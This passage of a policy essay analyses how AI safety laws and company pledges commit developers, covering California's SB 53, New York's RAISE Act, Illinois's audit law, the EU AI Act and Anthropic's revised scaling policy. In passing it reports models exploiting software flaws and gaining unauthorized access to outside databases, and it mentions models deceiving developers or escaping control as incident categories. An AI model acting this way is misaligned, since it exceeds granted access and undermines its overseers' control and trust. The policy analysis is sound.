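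The industry's own cost forecasts are usually worse than the regulator's. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which EPA forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high. Industry overestimates in the same study were somewhat larger. As *Technology Forcing* (1990) points out, lawyers and lobbyists cost much less than pollution control, so a company has good reason to spend money on making a rule look expensive.

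### Why these cases are a weak guide to AI

People remember the catalytic converter because it worked, but workplace limits on lead are less well known. Officials expected new smelting technologies that would keep lead out of the air, but the only American smelter to use one went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and employers relied mainly on protective equipment instead. People who look only at well-known examples of technology forcing will probably overestimate how often it succeeds.

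The reviews of cost forecasts have a similar problem. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for examples and could use only rules that someone had already studied in detail. They suspect that economists prefer to study rules based on economic incentives because economists see those rules as their own. Morgenstern's project was originally meant to examine whole classes of rules to avoid this problem, but the data were not good enough.

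It is also hard to know what firms would have done without the standard. A report for the Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter back to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s, long before the 1970 law. Tighter limits helped bring it into use, but so did cheaper components and competition between carmakers in an increasingly international market. Railroad deregulation and other changes unrelated to the rules would have cut sulfur dioxide emissions by about two million tons anyway. Comparing converters with airbags helps a little, but neither case shows what carmakers would have done without regulation.

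AI also changes faster than cars did. Carmakers had a little under four years between the law, signed at the end of 1970, and the first 1975 models, due on sale in the late summer of 1974. An AI developer that released four models a year would release about 15 in that time, and the last might have dangers nobody had thought of when the law passed. Cars, by contrast, had to pass essentially the same test for the same pollutants throughout the 1970s, so a company that improved its converter knew the improvement would count toward compliance.

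Ruckelshaus granted the carmakers the delay mainly because he feared problems in their factories. AI developers would hardly have this difficulty, because they need the time for research and can add a safeguard quickly once it is finished.

Waiting may also be more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. Ruckelshaus expected that requiring converters everywhere in 1975 would improve air quality only slightly, so an extra year did limited harm. When a converter failed, the car kept running normally and polluted more until someone fixed it. A regulator that postpones a safeguard against catastrophic misuse cannot assume there will be time to fix the problem afterwards.

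## What AI laws and company promises fix in advance, and how firmly

When Congress regulated car exhaust in 1970, it set numerical limits for carmakers to meet. No AI law passed so far sets a comparable limit on catastrophic risk for frontier developers. Most of these laws require a developer to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Legislators have fixed a procedure early but left the level of safety open. This is neither commitment nor waiting in the sense used in the economic models.

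How much an AI law commits anyone depends on what it fixes now, who decides the rest later, and how easily someone can undo it.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten matters, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, use outside evaluators, and protect unreleased models from theft.

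The law makes a developer's framework binding, but does not say where the thresholds should be or how much risk may remain. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. But the developer can change the framework at any time without approval, as long as it publishes any significant change and its reasons within 30 days.

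New York's initial bill was stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

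Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The new text drops the ban and adopts California's requirement to write and follow a framework (New York State Senate, 2026). The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

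Economic theory partly supports Hochul's objection. A developer could not have known in advance what counted as an unreasonable risk, because a court would have decided this later, perhaps after an accident. The court might also have expected more from a developer with better methods, as under a negligence rule. But the replacement removes the ban and lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, instead of specifying what counts as unreasonable.

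The lower fines could also make it profitable to break a promise. In the dollar example, a low-cost developer saves $30 million by promising the strict level and delivering the moderate one. The original maximum fine for a repeat violation would have canceled that saving, but a $3 million fine would leave the developer $27 million ahead unless the attorney general could prove many separate violations.

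The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same model and adds a yearly independent audit. The governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties start in 2028. The X Radio reported that lawmakers had postponed them from 2027 during the bill's passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because the main developers operate in all three states.

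### What theory predicts about self-written standards

When a developer writes its own standard, it already knows its costs, which avoids the regulator's biggest problem of not knowing them. But a self-written standard resembles the earlier menu without payments, in which every developer chose the moderate level. The developer has no legal reason to choose a demanding requirement, and will promise more only if customers, employees or investors reward it.

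Enforcement affects what a developer promises as well as what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year. If it promises to use the safeguard, skips it and gets caught, it loses $40 million, mostly in business. The chance of getting caught is 10 percent without an audit and 60 percent with one. The developer's best choice then depends on how much extra business the promise brings in:

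| Extra business from the promise | Without an audit | With an audit |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Promises the safeguard, then skips it | Makes no promise |
| $12 million | Promises the safeguard, then skips it | Promises the safeguard and uses it |

Without an audit, skipping the safeguard saves $10 million at an expected cost of $4 million. An audit raises the expected cost to $24 million, so the developer no longer makes promises it doesn't intend to keep. In the first row, the audit makes the developer more honest in its framework but doesn't make the model safer.

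A developer can also protect itself with vague wording. A broken promise to use "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to prove than a broken promise to block 95 percent of jailbreak attempts. The detail that officials demand in a framework therefore partly determines how much it binds the developer.

If promises become believable, they also reveal developers' costs. If customers in the dollar example would pay $40 million more for a strict promise they trusted, only the low-cost developer would make it, because keeping it would cost the high-cost developer an extra $60 million. A regulator could then tell which developer has low costs. If it used this knowledge to raise that developer's next requirement, the ratchet effect would return.

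The state laws create a mild version of this risk. They require a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices." If several developers promise a new safeguard, it may become a best practice, and the others will have to explain how they address it. A developer that expects this may hesitate to promise a safeguard it might later want to drop, but it might also welcome a norm its rivals find harder to meet.

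### What an audit adds

In Illinois, the auditor will report on whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any significant departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification.

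The audit makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer promised enough. A developer with a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities could pass every audit as long as it tested for that threshold and acted on the results. Such an audit is therefore much narrower than an independent review of a safety case, in which the reviewer judges whether the system is safe enough.

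To keep auditors independent, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient. There may also be few firms to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

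The audit date is an example of early commitment. A company that wants to audit frontier developers has known since July 2026 that it will have customers in 2028, so it can start hiring. Developers can use the same time to improve their records of safety decisions. But the notice gives them no reason to aim for a higher level of safety, because they will still decide what the auditor checks.

### Laws that leave more to officials

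The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives officials more power over the final level of safety. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

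The Act does not set a maximum level of risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter again each write a framework and define which risks are acceptable. Unlike the American states, the Commission can ask for further safety measures and restrict or recall a model. It can also change the computing threshold without a new law.

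A developer in Europe therefore chooses its safety level first, knowing that the Commission may later demand a higher one. This arrangement is close to the model in which the regulator waits. It lets the Commission respond to new dangers, but the ratchet effect applies to it too.

New York's officials have a smaller version of this power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting duties. The law doesn't explicitly let it set a level of safety. The National Law Review reports that the department has opened a registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. These preparations make it more believable that New York will enforce the duties it has kept.

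Australia has committed itself to much less so far. On November 10, 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety rules for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

- to maintain security controls;
- to identify and manage serious risks;
- to allow independent evaluation;
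- to report incidents rapidly;
- to publish a safety framework;
- to respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The announcement gave no start date, penalty size or definition of a frontier AI company. Developers can also tell from the last duty on the list that the requirements will change. A company deciding today how much to spend on safety for the Australian market therefore knows only roughly what kind of law to expect.

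The government announced its plans for the new law on the same day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. One recommendation was to explore "limited use protections," which encourage companies to report problems early by restricting how the authorities can use what a company discloses about an incident. The government accepted this recommendation, but its announcement of the new law did not mention such protections. They would only partly remove companies' reason to stay quiet, because the government could still tighten its rules for everyone after a disclosure.

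### What Congress might fix

Tam notes that several bills in Congress would create national rules, but none had become law by late November 2026. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a required level of safety, because models would have to meet government safety standards.

A draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would limit the government's power more tightly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found certain kinds of imminent risk.

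The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

This would protect developers well against hold-up by the government. But the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, sets no minimum level of safety to stop officials from being too lenient. Anthropic may sincerely think this is the right balance, but it would also benefit from the limits on the government's power.

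The table compares the main laws and proposals:

| Law or proposal | Fixed now | Left for later | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties to evaluate, reduce and report systemic risk | Developers define acceptable risk, and the Commission can demand more | The EU's parliament and member governments |
| California's SB 53 | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Developers set the safety level, and legislators may update definitions | State legislators or Congress |
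| New York's RAISE Act | The same duty, plus registration | Developers set the safety level, and a state office can add reporting rules | State legislators or Congress |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same duty, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Developers set the safety level, and auditors check that they follow their rules | State legislators or Congress |
| Australian announcement | Nothing binding | Definitions, penalties and start date | The government |
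| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing yet; it would fix duties to test and report, and strict conditions for blocking a model | Developers would write safety plans, and a judge would decide on blocking a model | Congress, by not passing it |

### How easily governments have changed course

Executive orders have been the weakest form of commitment in this field. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about the training and safety testing of very powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and he did not need a vote in Congress or new evidence about the risks to do so.

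A developer that had spent money only to comply with the order would have wasted some of it. But preparations for reporting on models above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may still have been useful, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier AI, which created a voluntary government review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins. Another president could revoke that order just as quickly.

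A statute is harder to repeal, but legislators can still postpone it. The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, were supposed to take effect in two stages, the first in August 2026 and the second in August 2027. An amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, days before the first deadline, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

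The EU justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This makes it a weaker example of hold-up than a delay granted because companies had not prepared. Still, companies that had prepared on time gained little, while those that had bet on a delay saved money. Frontier developers watching from outside could reasonably conclude that an EU deadline depends on whether the supporting work is finished.

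In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws is pre-emption, meaning that Congress overrides them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The first serious attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds.

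In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. By late November, none of the main attempts to override state laws had been made by statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

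Failed federal attempts may still have influenced state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were pending. Legislators in both states may have had other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the federal pressure mattered.

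A developer can still have an incentive to prepare for a law that may not survive. Under Kleit's formula, with the same costs as before, a developer that expected a one-in-three chance of relief would still make 89 percent of the ideal early investment. That calculation assumes the law requires something expensive that takes time to prepare. Writing a framework takes much less time, so a developer could wait for the political outcome before doing most of the work.

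### Freezing state laws

Some proposals would set a fixed period during which states could not pass new rules. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a freeze of this length.

A freeze works like the earlier guarantee, except that it would protect every developer, including those that don't invest. It might also last much longer than necessary. In the earlier example, a guarantee covering two models was enough, but a three-year freeze would cover 12 models at four releases a year.

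*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an exchange between Utah representative Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, and Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group. Fiefia argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers replied that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and worried that conflicting state rules would be especially expensive for small companies. His argument is weaker for the three frontier AI laws, which were largely written to match one another.

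The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal law. This is called floor pre-emption because the federal law sets a minimum.

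If federal law replaced the state rules completely, a developer would have to watch only one government, and a state could not raise its requirements after seeing what the developer could do. If federal law set only a floor, all 50 states could still do this, but there would be stronger protection against lax enforcement or repeal in any one state. Illinois has tried to get something similar for itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

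The prospects also depend on the new Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the election put AI high on the agenda but did not settle what lawmakers will do. They think states may move faster than Congress. A developer planning for 2028 therefore has to allow for a stricter federal law, a federal law that replaces state laws, and no federal law.

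### The case for changing the rules

Many people who work on these laws would say that some revisions break no promise. They argue that nobody understands frontier AI well enough to fix detailed requirements now, and that a government would do more harm by refusing to act on new evidence than by revising its rules. If a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, developers gain nothing from knowing for years that they will have to pass it.

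Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach in their Carnegie study of November 2026. They point out that risks that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 have since become documented concerns. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A detailed safety standard from September 2025 could easily have missed these problems. They want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the government hears about serious incidents.

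SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check this. Legislators evidently considered certainty as well as flexibility. Each developer's framework must also explain what would cause the developer to update it, although the developer chooses those triggers.

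Revisions like these do little to discourage investment in safety if they respond to facts that developers cannot control, as a good conditional rule does. The EU's delay partly meets this test, since no individual company could decide when the standards would be ready. Relaxing a requirement because no developer had prepared would fail the test, as would tightening a requirement only for the developer that had made the most progress.

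The defenders' case also depends on the law producing good evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which first set out the "trust but verify" approach in June 2025, found that much of companies' transparency was performative, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. SB 53 requires more disclosure, but it defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury or meets another part of the definition. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that might not count either, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk.

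New York's original law would have covered more of these cases. It required reports when a model acted without a user's request, or when someone stole its weights, if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower definition. When legislators removed the ban on unreasonable risk, they also gave up some of the evidence that could have helped them write a better requirement later.

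Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that even a flexible law involves lasting choices. They expect that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's approach for years. Those decisions require scarce expertise. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

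### What a company's promise is worth

Developers can commit themselves without a law. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic pledged that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause until the safeguards caught up. This was in effect a conditional rule with a required level of protection, which is more than the state laws demand.

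Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead relies on published safety roadmaps, which set goals for the company's safety work, and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

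This is the problem of time consistency in a private company. A promise to pause was a small burden on Anthropic in 2023, when the dangerous capabilities were still some way off. The burden grew much larger as those capabilities approached and competition increased, and by then the company had already received the benefits of making the promise. Critics could fairly say that the company abandoned the pledge just as it began to matter.

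In Anthropic's defense, the company had always allowed its board to amend the policy, and it announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the old text. If it was never going to pause alone, saying so was better than keeping a promise that governments and customers might have relied on. The racing model also gives some support to the claim that a developer gains little by staying out while a rival wins.

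But the same model suggests that the change gives rivals less reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals slow down when one firm can credibly commit to caution. A promise to pause only with a large lead is a weaker commitment, because a rival can release Anthropic from it by catching up. Nobody outside the companies can easily measure such a lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

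SB 53 would not prevent a developer from making a similar change to the framework the law requires. The developer would have to follow the old version until it made the change, and explain the change within 30 days. This may discourage a sudden retreat during a crisis, but it does not stop a developer from weakening its rules in advance.

A joint promise could better address companies' fear of falling behind. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Tam counts the accord among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration has preferred to legislation.

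Because rivals signed the accord together, each has less reason to fear that the others will skip the precautions. But it has no legal force, and Trump described it only as morally binding. Like the state laws, it covers how a company organizes its safety work and does not set an acceptable level of risk. A signatory that hired an auditor and then ignored the findings would risk its reputation but not a fine under the accord.

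State law may give the accord some indirect force. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company publicly claimed to be carrying out the accord's controls when it knew it was not, the state's attorney general might be able to sue. A company would therefore be safest saying as little as possible about what it was doing.
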